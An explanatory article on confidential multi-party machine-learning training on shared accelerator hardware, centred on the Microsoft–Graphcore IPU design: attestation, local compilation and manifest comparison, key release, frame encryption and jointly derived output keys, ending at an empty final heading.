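# Multi-party training and inference on shared hardware: how parties check that they agreed on the same program before releasing their data

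## Several parties sharing one machine without trusting one another

In multi-party training, several organisations train one machine-learning model together, and each contributes something it does not want the others to see, such as patient records, a training program, or a model it paid to develop. They often rent the hardware, so they also need to protect these contributions from the company that operates the machine. Confidential computing, a field of computer security, addresses this situation with processors that hide code and data from the machine's operator even while processing them. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (Duy, Noh and colleagues, 2021) identifies a 2016 proposal by Ohrimenko and colleagues as the first such scheme for multi-party machine learning. In that scheme, several data owners train a shared model inside a protected area of a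 cloud provider's processor.

### A developer, two hospitals and a cloud operator

Suppose a company, the developer, has written a program that trains a model to find bleeding in head scans, and has a partly trained model to start from. Two hospitals have scans and their diagnoses, but neither has enough to train a good model alone. The developer rents a server with accelerator chips from a cloud operator, and they all agree that the finished model will go to the developer and both hospitals.

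The developer owns the program and the starting model. The program includes choices such as the learning rate, which can themselves be trade secrets. The model consists of an architecture (the number of layers and how they are connected) and weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The hospitals own the data. The operator owns only the machine, but whoever controls an ordinary server can read the memory of every program on it.

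The hospitals fear the operator and each other, because neither may show its patients' records to another institution. They have most reason to fear the developer, whose program will handle every scan and could save copies. The developer in turn fears that the operator or a hospital will steal the starting weights. These risks remain even if the operator is honest, because an intruder with an administrator's password has the same powers. The usual precaution is to treat the host, meaning the server and its system software, as hostile.

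The hospitals want to read the developer's program before it touches their data, but the developer wants to keep it secret. Duy and colleagues describe systems that run a secret program inside a sandbox, a layer of software that lets it send data only through approved channels. In the example, the developer takes the simpler course of showing the hospitals the training script while keeping the starting weights secret. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes a design by Microsoft and the chip maker Graphcore that is based on the same division.

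### Why a contract or ordinary encryption is not enough

A contract between the parties lets a hospital sue only after a leak, and the hospital may never learn of the leak because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Removing names from the records doesn't help much either. Ay, Topaloglu and Zhang (2026), in *Safeguarding biomedical AI*, describe how somebody matched a supposedly anonymous health record with the voter register and identified it as that of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts. Head scans are harder to anonymise because they contain the shape of the patient's face. Ay, Topaloglu and Zhang also consider access controls and privacy law insufficient once data are used for training, since a trained model can memorise parts of the data and later reveal them.

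The hospitals could keep the scans on site, train separately and send only the changes to the weights, which is called federated learning. This avoids pooling the data, but the updates can still reveal some of it. Ay and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers reconstructed input images from unprotected updates, at least when each update drew on only a few images.

Ordinary encryption protects a scan on disk and on the network, but not while it is being processed. To multiply a pixel by a weight, the processor needs both numbers unencrypted, and the host can then read them too.

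Cryptographic multi-party computation avoids this without trusted hardware. The parties compute on encrypted data, or on random-looking fragments of it, so nobody sees the others' inputs, but the computation is much slower. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 such systems and projected their speed for a language model with 70 billion weights. A single token (a word or piece of a word) would take about two minutes with the fastest family of protocols and several hours with the slowest, compared with tens of milliseconds without protection. The two-minute figure leaves out about 1.4 terabytes of key material that the parties must prepare beforehand. The largest model anyone has run under full cryptographic protection has 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024. Even for a 7-billion-weight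 model, *From Models to Services* (2026) reports about five minutes per token, in a system that protects the data only as long as all three computing parties follow the protocol. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments*, point out that many protocols rest on the same assumption, which is weak among competitors who could gain by cheating. These figures are all for using a finished model. Training repeats the computation for every example, many times over, and adds a second pass to adjust the weights.

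### Hashes, keys and key exchange

The other option is to send the data encrypted and decrypt it inside the chip, where the host cannot read it. This requires three cryptographic tools.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, typically 256 bits. The same file always gives the same number. Changing one character gives an entirely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Two hospitals that each hold a copy of a huge program can therefore check whether their copies match by reading the hashes, 64 characters each, over the telephone.

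Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Each hospital encrypts its scans under a random key before they leave its premises, and can then give the encrypted scans to anyone, including the operator. The Microsoft and Graphcore design uses AES-GCM, which also attaches a short tag to each piece of encrypted data, so that decryption fails if the piece was altered in transit. A data stream is a sequence of inputs or outputs that belong to one party and are encrypted under one key. The two hospitals' scans form two data streams, and the developer's starting weights form a third.

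Each hospital still has to get its data key to the chip, and every message to the chip passes through the host. Diffie–Hellman key exchange lets the hospital and the chip agree on a secret number over this channel. Both start from a public number g and do their arithmetic modulo a large public prime. The hospital picks a secret number a and sends g^a; the chip picks a secret number b and sends g^b. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both get g^(ab). The host sees g^a and g^b but has no practical way to compute g^(ab) from them. The hospital can now encrypt its data key under the shared number and send it to the chip. Vaswani and colleagues use an elliptic-curve variant, which follows the same steps with points on a curve in place of powers of g.

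The scheme's one weakness is that the hospital cannot tell where g^b came from. The host could hold back the chip's number, send one of its own and carry out the exchange in the chip's place. The hospital would then encrypt its data key for the operator. One purpose of attestation is to prevent this substitution.

### From a training script to a binary

The developer writes the training program as a script in a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, and a competent reader at the hospital can follow it. Chips can't run the script directly, so a machine-learning compiler splits each layer among the chip's cores, assigns weights and parts of the input to each core, orders the operations and writes the machine code, called the binary. Graphcore's GC200 chip has 1,472 cores, and its compiler fixes all of this before the run, including each transfer of data between the host and the chip. On a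 GPU, the more common kind of accelerator, software on the host keeps directing the work during the run, so the parties have to trust some of that software as well.

Hardly anyone can tell what a binary does by reading it, and the same script can compile to different machine code under another compiler version or optimisation setting. The parties therefore have to agree on the workload configuration as well as the code. The configuration covers all other settings that affect what runs, from compiler options to firmware versions. Graphcore's extended compiler also emits a job manifest, a file that holds the binaries' hashes and specifies when the chip uses each data stream and key.

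### Trusted execution environments and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the host cannot read or change. Intel's SGX isolates a single program, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Some accelerators, including Nvidia's GPUs, now have TEEs too. Data inside the TEE are unencrypted, and the chip computes at close to its normal speed. Vaswani and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 5 per cent in training, and this small slowdown is why people accept having to trust the hardware.

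The parties have to trust all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold, which is called the trusted computing base. With SGX, this is the processor, its firmware and the one program inside the enclave. With a virtual machine, it usually also includes an entire operating system.

The hospital cannot see any of this. The operator could claim to have a TEE without having one, or could load a different program into a real one. The hospital uses remote attestation, which depends on digital signatures, to detect either case. The holder of a private key can compute a signature on a document, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

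The chip contains a secret that never leaves it, and it derives a private signing key from that secret. The manufacturer issues a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip it made. When the host loads a program into the TEE, the hardware hashes the code and settings, and this hash is called the measurement. The hardware then creates and signs an attestation report, a short document containing the measurement and the chip's number for the key exchange (the g^b above).

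A relying party is anyone who checks an attestation report before handing over a secret, so the developer and both hospitals are all relying parties. Each of them does the following:

1. It follows the certificates up to the manufacturer's root key, which it already has, and looks up whether the manufacturer has withdrawn any of them.
2. It checks the signature on the report.
3. It compares the measurement with its reference value, the measurement it expects.
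4. It makes sure that the report is new and not a recording from an earlier job.

If the checks pass, the hospital completes the key exchange using the number in the report, then sends its data key, a step called key release. The host can no longer trick the hospital by substituting its own number, because it cannot produce the chip's signature on that number.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, separates the verifier, who examines the report, from the relying party, who acts on the result. A hospital can do both, or it can pay a specialist to examine reports, but then it has to trust the specialist.

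*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) notes that the basic measurement covers only the initial state of the TEE. If the program fetches more code later, that code is missing from the report unless the system keeps a separate protected log of what it loads.

### What attestation leaves open

It is easy to take a valid attestation report for proof that the scans are safe. The hospital in fact needs answers to four questions:

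- Is this the program we agreed on?
- Is that program harmless?
- Is it what is running?
- Is the hardware genuine?

Attestation lets the hospital detect two attacks by the operator. If the operator runs a software imitation of a TEE, the imitation has no key certified by a manufacturer, and the hospital notices at once. If the chip is genuine but the operator has loaded a doctored binary, the measurement differs from the reference value, and the hospital does not release its own key.

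Suppose the developer shows the hospitals one script, compiles a different one, and sends them that program's hash as the reference value. Every check succeeds because the chip is genuine and the running program matches the reference value, so the hospitals release their keys to a program that none of them has read. Imamura writes that a party in this position can confirm only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE".

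The developer could also be honest about the hash, but the agreed script contains a few lines that store fragments of scans in the model's weights, and the hospitals' reviewers missed them. Those lines could just as well be an innocent bug. Either way, the patients' data leave with the finished model, even though everyone has the program they agreed on and it is running on a genuine chip.

Attestation alone therefore answers only the last two questions. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) prescribe two further steps for the others in *They don't care about this*, whose example includes hospitals that pool patient data. Someone has to inspect the source code, and someone has to recompile it and get the measured binary. The second step needs a reproducible build, which produces the same binary, bit for bit, whoever runs it. Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, in *Why Should I Trust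 Your Code?*, doubt that inspection can be relied on so heavily, because people still find critical flaws in code many years after its release.

There are four main positions on what the parties should do about this:

- Vaswani and colleagues would have every party review the script and configuration, compile them itself, and confirm that all get the same manifest and binaries before anyone releases a key.
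- Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Graphcore design, would have providers enter their code in a transparency log, a public, append-only record whose entries nobody can remove or alter unnoticed. Auditors can then examine the code later and hold its provider to account.
- Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*, compile the code once, inside a TEE that signs a statement linking the source to the binary, so that nobody has to repeat the compilation.
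- Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, writes with treaties between rival states in mind and drops the reliance on a chip maker's signature that the other three proposals share. Devices on the network cables record what goes in and out of the machines, and computers that each side trusts separately redo random samples of the work and compare the results.

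## Every party compiles the workload and compares the result

The idea that each party should check the program for itself is the oldest of the four. Researchers at Microsoft developed it for ordinary processors in 2016. Two of them, Cédric Fournet and Kapil Vaswani, later helped adapt it to Graphcore's accelerator, where a compiler turns the script that people read into the code that the chip runs.

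### The 2016 protocol

In *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues, 2016), the parties first agree on one piece of machine-learning code that all of them can read. The operator loads this code into an SGX TEE. Each party encrypts its dataset under its own key and uploads it, but releases the key only when an attestation report contains the measurement of the code the party reviewed. Inside the TEE, the code decrypts the datasets, trains one model on all of them and encrypts the model for the parties.

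Each party has the code and can compute the reference value from it, so no party has to trust another's claim about what is running.

A hospital that reviews code for an SGX machine has to look for leaks through memory access patterns as well as for code that openly steals data. SGX hides the contents of memory, but the host can still observe which locations a program touches. If a program looks in one place for patients with a bleed and in another for patients without, the host learns the diagnosis without decrypting anything. Ohrimenko and colleagues rewrote five machine learning methods, including neural networks and decision trees, so that the pattern of memory accesses does not depend on the data.

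Later systems kept the same order of steps. In *Secure Collaborative Training and Inference for XGBoost* (2020), each client checks that the expected code has loaded and then encrypts its data key for the TEE. The work runs on a tree of TEEs, so the client checks only the root, and each TEE checks those directly below it. *Papaya* (2021) describes a federated learning system whose developers publish the TEE program's source code and the hash of its binary, so that outsiders can rebuild the program and compare hashes. Users in *Sharing without Showing* (2024) can also compile the published source and compare the resulting hash with the one in the attestation report. Because the source is public in these last two systems, compiling it locally reveals nothing confidential.

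The amount of code the parties must verify also matters. Hynes, Cheng and Song (2018), in *Efficient Deep Learning on Multi-Source Private Data*, base each data provider's trust on "manual or automatic verification" of the algorithm. To leave less to verify, they used TVM, a machine-learning compiler that generates only the operations a given model needs. Their supporting software is about 1,500 lines, compared with more than 100,000 for a conventional numerical library and the operating-system layer it requires. The 1,500 lines exclude the code that TVM generates, which a careful reviewer would also have to consider.

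### The rule in the Graphcore design

*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) gives a revised account of the Microsoft and Graphcore design for Graphcore's chip, the Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU). It starts from the assumptions a single owner would make. The owner trusts the script and the configuration. The owner also trusts the framework and the compiler "for integrity", meaning to translate the script correctly into a manifest and binaries.

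Parties who distrust one another cannot start from there. In the example of the two hospitals, the developer wrote the script, chose the settings and ran the compiler, so the hospitals would be trusting the developer. Vaswani and colleagues address this in one sentence, which says that all parties review the script and the configuration, then confirm that "they all locally compile to the same manifest and binaries".

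In 2022 the team wrote that the assumptions "can be addressed" in this way, and a year later that they "can be met". The stronger wording is better justified for the script than for the compiler. A hospital can learn what the script does by reviewing it, and can confirm that the developer did not swap the binary by compiling the script locally. But if everyone uses the same compiler, a fault in it will give everyone the same faulty binary.

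Each hospital's protection comes from its own compilation. Suppose the developer and the second hospital conspire and both announce a false hash. The first hospital has compiled the script it read, so it has its own manifest and will refuse to release its key to a chip that reports a different one. It doesn't need a majority to agree with it. Comparing results before the job is still useful because it reveals disagreements before anyone rents a machine, but a hospital that copies a colleague's hash instead of compiling the script itself relies entirely on that colleague's honesty.

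The best argument for the rule is that a competent, careful party can protect itself even if everyone else in the project is dishonest, provided that the compiler and the hardware are sound. But the rule burdens the hospitals, because each one needs a compiler and somebody who can read a training script. In the workflow that Vaswani and colleagues lay out in detail, only the developer has a compiler, and the data providers have just an encryption tool and a program for verifying reports.

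### From the script to matching manifests

Vaswani and colleagues leave the practical steps of the comparison to the parties. With the features that Graphcore documents for its ordinary software, the developer and the hospitals could proceed like this:

1. They agree on the source. The developer sends the hospitals the training script and any code of its own that the script imports. Everyone hashes the files, so that nobody ends up reviewing an older draft.
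2. They agree on the settings. Graphcore's *Features*, a chapter of its PyTorch guide, lists six groups of options that change how the software compiles and runs a model, including numerical precision and where the data are stored. The parties can put the options in a text file, one to a line, and hash that too. A single line can change the job completely: one of the four in Graphcore's sample file turns on synthetic data.
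3. They agree on exact versions of the framework and the compiler, since an option missing from the file takes its default value, and defaults may change between releases. They should also replace automatic choices with fixed ones. Graphcore's *Python API*, the equivalent documentation for TensorFlow, describes a setting that leaves the software to decide in which order it uses the chips.
4. Each party compiles on its own premises. The TensorFlow software has a setting for offline compilation under which it never tries to connect to an IPU, so a hospital should be able to do this on an ordinary server. The compiler writes self-contained binaries that the operator can load later.
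5. They compare the manifests and the unencrypted binaries, or the hashes of both. Comparing the encrypted binaries would be useless, because the extended compiler encrypts them under a new random key each time and two identical programs come out as different files.
6. When the operator sets up the job, a security controller on the accelerator board hashes the manifest it has received and includes the hash in the attestation report. Each hospital compares it with the hash of the manifest that it compiled itself. If they match, it can go on to key exchange and key release.

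If the manifests differ at the fifth step, the parties have to stop and find out whether somebody has cheated or two computers have produced harmless variants of the same program.

If the script is revised, everyone must review and compile it again, but the hospitals don't need to re-encrypt their scans. Vaswani and colleagues explain in the 2022 version that the encrypted format does not depend on details such as the batch size or which cores will read the data, so a hospital can encrypt a stream once, store it and use it to train several models.

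### What the job manifest contains

Apart from the binaries' hashes, one for each IPU in the job, the manifest is mostly a timetable for moving data. The chip reads its input from a buffer in the host's memory, perhaps 256 megabytes in size, which the host's software keeps refilling with encrypted data. The buffer cannot hold a whole dataset, and each of the chip's encryption engines can hold only 16 keys at once, so the compiler divides the job at synchronisation points, where the chip and the host coordinate the next transfer. For each of these points, the manifest specifies:

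- the key region for each stream that the chip will read or write next, a region being a set of addresses that share a key;
- the part of the buffer that each region occupies;
- the position in the stream at which the current portion starts;
- the slots in the encryption engines that hold each key, and the groups of cores that use each slot.

Vaswani and colleagues include an example in which one party supplies code and two supply images and labels, as the developer and the two hospitals do. The example uses five keys. Key 0 encrypts the developer's program, keys 1 and 2 encrypt the two hospitals' data, key 3 encrypts the checkpoints (copies of the half-trained model, saved in case the machine fails), and key 4 encrypts the finished model.

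| Synchronisation point | Contents of the buffer | Keys that the chip loads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3 and 4, for later output |
| 1 | The encrypted program | 0 |
| 2 | First batch of images and labels from both hospitals | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | Second batch from both | – |
| 4 | A checkpoint, written by the chip under key 3 | – |
| 5 | Final batch from both | – |
| 6 | The trained model, written by the chip under key 4 | – |

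A hospital can see from this timetable alone when the chip will use its key and how many output streams there are. Here there are two, the checkpoint and the model, so a third would need an explanation. The hospital cannot tell from the timetable whether the program stores scans in the model's weights, because the model is supposed to leave the chip.

The host's software, which the parties do not trust, also reads the manifest so that it can request the right keys at the right times. If it departs from the manifest's timetable, the chip tries to decrypt data with the wrong key, decryption fails and the job stops. The operator can always stop a job, for example by cutting the power, and Vaswani and colleagues offer no guarantee against that.

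Besides the manifest, the parties have to agree on the details of the particular run, including which party supplies each input and who receives the key to the finished model. The attestation report has a separate hash for these details. A hospital that checks only the manifest could end up helping to train a model for a company it doesn't know.

### Why this chip suits the method

The comparison checks only what the binary specifies, so if the host can still influence the computation after the binary loads, two parties can have identical binaries and still not know what will happen to their data.

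The IPU's compiler fixes even the transfers to and from the host in advance, so the host controls very little during a run. Graphcore (2024) describes in workshop slides how its software compiles a model into a single graph with both the forward pass, which computes a prediction, and the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights. Every core has its own memory on the chip, and reading from it always takes the same time, so the compiler can schedule instructions exactly. In each round, the cores wait for one another, exchange data and compute, and they can go through many rounds without the host.

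Vaswani and colleagues conclude that the binary "defines its entire data and control flow". They contrast this with GPUs, which the host directs, and with GuardNN, an earlier proposal for a protected accelerator. GuardNN encrypts its inputs and outputs, but whoever controls the host can tamper with the instruction order. Comparing binaries would not help much on such a machine, because the binary only partly determines the result.

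Regular memory access also prevents most of the leak that Ohrimenko and colleagues had to remove by rewriting their algorithms. One job occupies the whole IPU, so no other program can run beside it and observe its memory use. The host can still see the size and number of the batches, and how long each takes.

The drawback is that the chip has only about 900 megabytes of memory. That is enough for at most 450 million weights at two bytes each, and the data and intermediate results need room as well. A larger model has to run across several chips or load its weights in portions. Vaswani and colleagues built their prototype for one IPU, and that generation of hardware sends data between chips unencrypted. They tested it with image classifiers of up to 110 layers on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Head scans would be a much larger workload, and a language model would be larger still.

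### Integrity, down to the last bit

Vaswani and colleagues define integrity for training to mean that the trained model is "bitwise equivalent" to the model the parties would have obtained without an attacker. A difference in even one bit of one weight violates the guarantee. For inference, every request must give the same result as it would without an attacker.

This standard is strict, so the parties don't have to agree on how large a deviation is suspicious. A hospital could not tell from a small drop in accuracy whether the operator had interfered or training had gone less well than hoped. The standard assumes that training is deterministic. If the program shuffles the data or rounds numbers at random, the random numbers have to come from a seed that the parties agree on along with the other settings.

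The definition compares two runs of the same program on the same kind of chip. The hospital can't use it to check the finished model on its own computers, because an IPU and an ordinary processor carry out some operations slightly differently. Graphcore's PyTorch guide allows for these differences in its examples, with tolerances of one part in ten thousand. The definition also doesn't cover the quality of the program or the data. If the agreed script is bad, or one of the hospitals has mislabelled its scans, the parties will get a bad model even with perfect integrity.

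The experiments only partly support the claim. Vaswani and colleagues ran the same training code with and without protection and found that both models had the same prediction accuracy. This is a weaker result than bitwise equality, because two models with different weights can be equally accurate. Neither run included an attacker.

### What the developer has to reveal

If every party must compile the script, the developer has to show the hospitals everything the compiler needs, including the model's architecture, the training method and the batch size. The hospitals also learn how many weights each layer has.

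The extended compiler treats the starting weights as a data stream, like the scans. The binary contains instructions to read the weights from the buffer but not the weights themselves, so a hospital compiles the same binary without learning their values. The developer sends the weights encrypted when the job runs.

Vaswani and colleagues also mention the learning rate as a parameter that the developer encrypts. Encryption can keep the learning rate secret only if the script reads it as an input during the run, and the same is true of any other number. In Graphcore's TensorFlow documentation, the sample training loop has the learning rate, 0.000001, written directly in the script. A developer who followed that example would show the learning rate to every reviewer, so encrypting it afterwards would be pointless.

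Some choices have to be fixed in the script, because the compiler divides up the chip's memory in advance and needs the size of everything. Graphcore's TensorFlow software, for example, reports an error if any dimension of the input data is undefined. If the script reads the learning rate as an input, a developer can change it without asking the hospitals to recompile, but adding a layer requires every party to compile again.

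The secret starting weights are less dangerous to the hospitals than secret code would be. The reviewed program multiplies and adds them at fixed points, and no choice of weights can add an instruction or open another output stream, though the weights do affect what the model learns.

The developer also encrypts the binary before uploading it. This hides the architecture from the operator but not from the hospitals, which have already compiled their own copies.

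This matters little to a company that trains a well-known type of network from expensive starting weights. But a company whose whole business is a new architecture would have to give that architecture to two hospitals and trust their staff to keep it secret, so it could not use the rule as Vaswani and colleagues state it.

Other researchers have tried to keep the code secret without asking data owners to trust it blindly. *Citadel* (2021) splits the program into two parts. The first handles the data and runs in a separate TEE for each data owner, and both that owner and the developer check it by attestation. The second combines the results without access to the data, and its code stays private to the developer. Reviewers have less code to read, but the developer must be able to keep the valuable code out of the part that handles the data.

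In *Confidential Attestation* (2020), only the developer sees the program. Both sides attest a small public program, which receives the secret binary inside the TEE and checks it against agreed security rules before running it. The hospital then relies on the rules and the checker instead of reading the program itself. The rules would have to be very good, because a rule that restricts where the program can send data would not stop it from storing scans in the finished model, which is a permitted output.

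Vaswani and colleagues also sketch a variant, which they did not build, where the developer sends an encrypted script to an SGX TEE on the host and the compiler runs inside the TEE. That would hide the script from the hospitals, but they could no longer compile it themselves, and everyone would have to trust Intel's processor and much more software.

### The check missing from the prototype

Once a hospital has matched its manifest against the attestation report, it knows which manifest the chip received. Something must still ensure that the binary in the chip's memory matches the hash in that manifest.

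In the design, a small program called the bootloader loads the binary and hashes it. The bootloader's own measurement is in the attestation report. A copy runs on every core and fetches that core's part of the binary from the host in encrypted blocks of up to a kilobyte. The hardware decrypts each block and checks its tag. The bootloader then checks a number attached to the block, which encodes the chip, the core and the block's place in the sequence, so the host cannot repeat blocks or change their order. Finally, it hashes the decrypted code. The cores combine their hashes into one for the whole binary. The security controller compares this hash with the one in the manifest and stops the job if they differ.

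Vaswani and colleagues did not implement this last comparison. Their prototype's bootloader loads and decrypts the blocks and checks their order, but it never hashes the result. They list this as a gap and warn that a host could replace the encrypted code or its key.

An operator acting alone still cannot make a block with a valid tag, because it does not know the key that encrypts the program. The developer does know the key.

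Suppose the hospitals have reviewed the agreed script thoroughly, and all three parties have compiled it and got the same manifest. The developer then writes a second program that copies scans, fits it to the same timetable, encrypts it under the same key with the right block numbers and uploads it in place of the first. The attestation report contains the hash of the agreed manifest, so both hospitals release their keys. Every tag and block number is correct, so the prototype runs the second program on the hospitals' data.

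The second program could easily leak the scans. On this chip, the code on each core marks outgoing packets for encryption, and the hardware sends unmarked packets unencrypted. If the program didn't mark its packets, the operator could read the scans. Even if the operator is honest, the program could put the scans in the model, which the developer later collects.

The full design would prevent this, because the second program has a different hash. Without the comparison, the prototype can protect the parties from the operator but cannot hold the developer to the agreed binary. The prototype also simplifies the buffer layout by putting code, data, labels, checkpoints and output in one region, whereas the design puts streams with different keys in different regions. Vaswani and colleagues report no trial in which separate parties compiled the same script and compared the results. They measured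 the overhead of encrypted training on this chip, but did not test the protection the design is meant to give the parties from one another.

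## How decryption keys are released after attestation

If the chip compares the loaded binary with the hash in the manifest, as the full Graphcore design requires, a hospital knows which program will run. The hospital must still deliver its data key to that chip alone. In the protocol that Vaswani and colleagues describe, each party uploads its encrypted data, examines one attestation report and sends one package of keys. It can then stay offline for the rest of the job.

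### Locking the accelerator

A hospital encrypts its scans and diagnoses under a new random key. It then makes a key share, which is its number for the Diffie–Hellman exchange, and signs the share with the private key for its certificate. It uploads the encrypted data, the share, the signature and the certificate. The developer does the same with the encrypted binary and starting weights.

Anyone can then start the job, including the operator. The host passes the manifest and all the parties' shares, signatures and certificates to the security controller on the accelerator board, which takes six steps:

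1. It waits until no transfer between the host and the accelerator is under way.
2. It switches the accelerator into a trusted mode, in which the host can no longer reach the chip's memory or settings. Only a reset ends this mode, and the reset erases the memory and the keys.
3. It overwrites the memory of every core, so that nothing from an earlier job survives.
4. It hashes the accelerator's settings.
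5. It checks each party's signature on its key share.
6. It makes a new key share of its own and signs an attestation report.

Without the fifth step, the host could replace a hospital's share with one of its own and pose as that hospital, for instance to collect the key to the finished model.

### What each party checks

The controller's signature depends on a secret that even the manufacturer never learns. When the controller starts for the first time, it draws a random number and stores it where only its first layer of firmware can read it. Nobody can change that layer after manufacture. The two layers above it can receive updates, and the controller derives three signing keys:

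- The card identity key depends only on the secret, so it stays the same for the life of the board.
- The platform identity key also depends on the hash of the second firmware layer.
- The attestation key depends on the hashes of both updatable layers, and it signs the reports.

An update therefore changes the attestation key, and an old version with a known flaw does not have its replacement's key.

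The report contains hashes of the manifest, the bootloader and the accelerator's settings. It also contains a separate hash of the run's details, which include the controller's key share, the fingerprints (hashes) of all the parties' certificates, the assignment of streams, and who will receive the model. If the job resumes after an interruption, the details also identify the checkpoint.

Each hospital makes four checks before it sends anything secret:

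1. It follows the controller's certificates from the attestation key back to the card identity key, and checks that nobody has revoked any of them.
2. It confirms that this card identity key is the one in the certificate that the manufacturer issued for the board.
3. If the board's firmware has changed since manufacture, it looks for an update certificate that approves the new version's hash.
4. It reviews the manifest and the details of the run.

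The hospital can tell that the report is new because it covers the parties' key shares, including the one the hospital made for this job.

Vaswani and colleagues are inconsistent about who issues the update certificates. In the main text of the 2023 paper, the manufacturer issues them, but in an appendix the cloud provider does, and the hospitals distrust the cloud provider. The provider could not install its own firmware, because the controller accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer. But if the provider issued the certificates, it could keep approving an old signed version after somebody had found a vulnerability in it. The hospitals would do better to insist on certificates from the manufacturer.

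### Sending the data key

If all four checks succeed, party p computes a wrapping key, a key that encrypts other keys on their way to the chip:

`w_p = KDF[x_p · Y](X_p || Y || M)`

- `x_p` is the party's private key share, a secret random number. Its public share is `X_p = x_p · G`, where G is a fixed public point on an elliptic curve and the dot means adding the point to itself `x_p` times.
- `y` is the controller's private share for this run, and `Y = y · G` is its public share, which the hospital takes from the attestation report.
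- `M` is the job manifest, and `||` joins items end to end.
- `KDF` is a key derivation function. It takes a secret, here in square brackets, and some further input that can be public, and produces a key that looks random to anyone without the secret.

The controller computes `KDF[y · X_p](X_p || Y || M)`. It gets the same key, because `x_p · Y` and `y · X_p` both equal `x_p · y · G`, a point the host cannot compute.

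The hospital puts its data key for each stream in a package, along with a nonce, a random number that it picks for this run. It encrypts the package with `w_p`, and the host carries it to the controller. The encryption is authenticated, so the package opens only with `w_p`.

Including the manifest in the wrapping key formula gives the hospital a second safeguard. If the operator hands the controller a doctored manifest M′ with an extra output stream, the report will contain the hash of M′, which the hospital should notice at its fourth check. If a bug in the hospital's software skips that comparison, the hospital still derives its wrapping key from the manifest M that it compiled, while the controller derives one from M′. The two keys differ, so the controller can't open the package and the data key stays secret.

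The safeguard fails if the hospital's software fills in the formula with whatever manifest the host sends with the report. It also doesn't cover the list of model receivers or the other parties' certificates, which the appendix places among the details of the run, so the hospital has to check them separately.

### How the chip reads encrypted data

The chip fetches data, like the program, in encrypted blocks of at most one kilobyte, called frames. Each frame consists of a 16-byte initialisation vector (IV), a number the cipher may use only once with each key, followed by the encrypted contents and a 16-byte tag. The largest frame therefore holds 992 bytes of data, so a 512 by 512 pixel slice of a head scan, at two bytes per pixel, would need 529 frames.

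AES-GCM, the cipher in this design, turns the key and the IV into a string of random-looking bits and flips each data bit where the string has a 1. If two frames share a key and an IV, they also share the string. Anyone can then combine the two encrypted frames to cancel it out and see where the unencrypted frames differ. Repeated IVs also let an attacker forge authentication tags. The compiler avoids repeats by building each IV from the stream's type, the stream's number and the frame's position in the stream.

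The same numbering lets the chip catch repeated or reordered data, as it does with blocks of the program. The tag does not show when a frame should arrive, so frame 7 has a valid tag even if the host delivers it twice. The program on each core therefore computes the expected IV before every read and compares it with the one that arrives. If frame 7 arrives in place of frame 8, the core raises a security exception. A dedicated wire carries the exception to the controller, which ends the job.

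A hospital that reuses an encrypted stream for several jobs must re-encrypt the whole stream under a new key if it changes any of the data. If it corrected one diagnosis and re-encrypted only that frame under the same key, the old and new versions of the frame would have the same IV. The host could compare the two versions, and it could deliver the outdated one without triggering an exception.

Each core can use only one key at a time. In a job with two hospitals, the compiler may therefore assign a separate group of cores to each hospital's stream, and the groups exchange the decrypted scans inside the chip.

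### Keys that every party helps to make

The chip also encrypts what it writes, and if one party chose the key for that, it could read the checkpoints and the finished model without the others' consent. The controller instead derives these keys from all the parties' nonces. With n parties, where `s_1,Y` to `s_n,Y` are their nonces for the run in which the controller's share is Y, the keys are:

`k_save = KDF[s_1,Y ... s_n,Y]('ck')` for the checkpoints

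`k_m = KDF[s_1,Y ... s_n,Y]('m')` for the finished model

`k_load = KDF[s_1,Z ... s_n,Z]('ck')` for reading the checkpoints of an earlier run Z

The labels 'ck' and 'm' make the function produce two unrelated keys from the same nonces.

These keys have to be new for each run because checkpoint numbering restarts with each job. If the chip reused an old key, it would encrypt new weights with IVs it had already used with that key. One honest party is enough to prevent this. As long as the first hospital picks a new random nonce and keeps it secret, the derived keys are new and nobody else can compute them, even if the developer and the second hospital reuse last month's nonces or publish theirs on the internet.

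An interrupted job can resume only if every party agrees, because each must resend its nonce from the earlier run. If one hospital has deleted its nonce, no party can read the checkpoints.

Vaswani and colleagues allow receivers to get `k_m`, the key to the finished model, in two ways. The controller can send it to each receiver, encrypted under that receiver's wrapping key, or the parties can send one another their nonces and compute it themselves. If they exchange nonces, the last party to send could withhold its nonce and be the only one able to decrypt the model. Anyone with all the nonces can also compute `k_save` and read every checkpoint of the run, and a series of half-trained models may reveal more about the scans than the finished model does. The hospitals should therefore have the controller send the key.

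### What dishonest parties can still do

If the developer and the second hospital conspire, they cannot get the first hospital's data key or nonce, but they can still influence the job, for example by feeding in bad data. The design assumes that each party supplies its own streams honestly, and the attestation report contains no hash of the streams' contents. A party that conspires with the operator can also encrypt new frames while the job is running, with the right IVs and valid tags, so the developer could choose its starting weights after the first hospital has released its key.

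They will also receive the finished model, as agreed, and they know everything that went into it except the first hospital's scans. If the model has memorised something that isn't in their own data, they can infer that it came from those scans, and encryption cannot prevent this.

Finally, each of them can stop the job by refusing to send its keys.

### The example from start to finish

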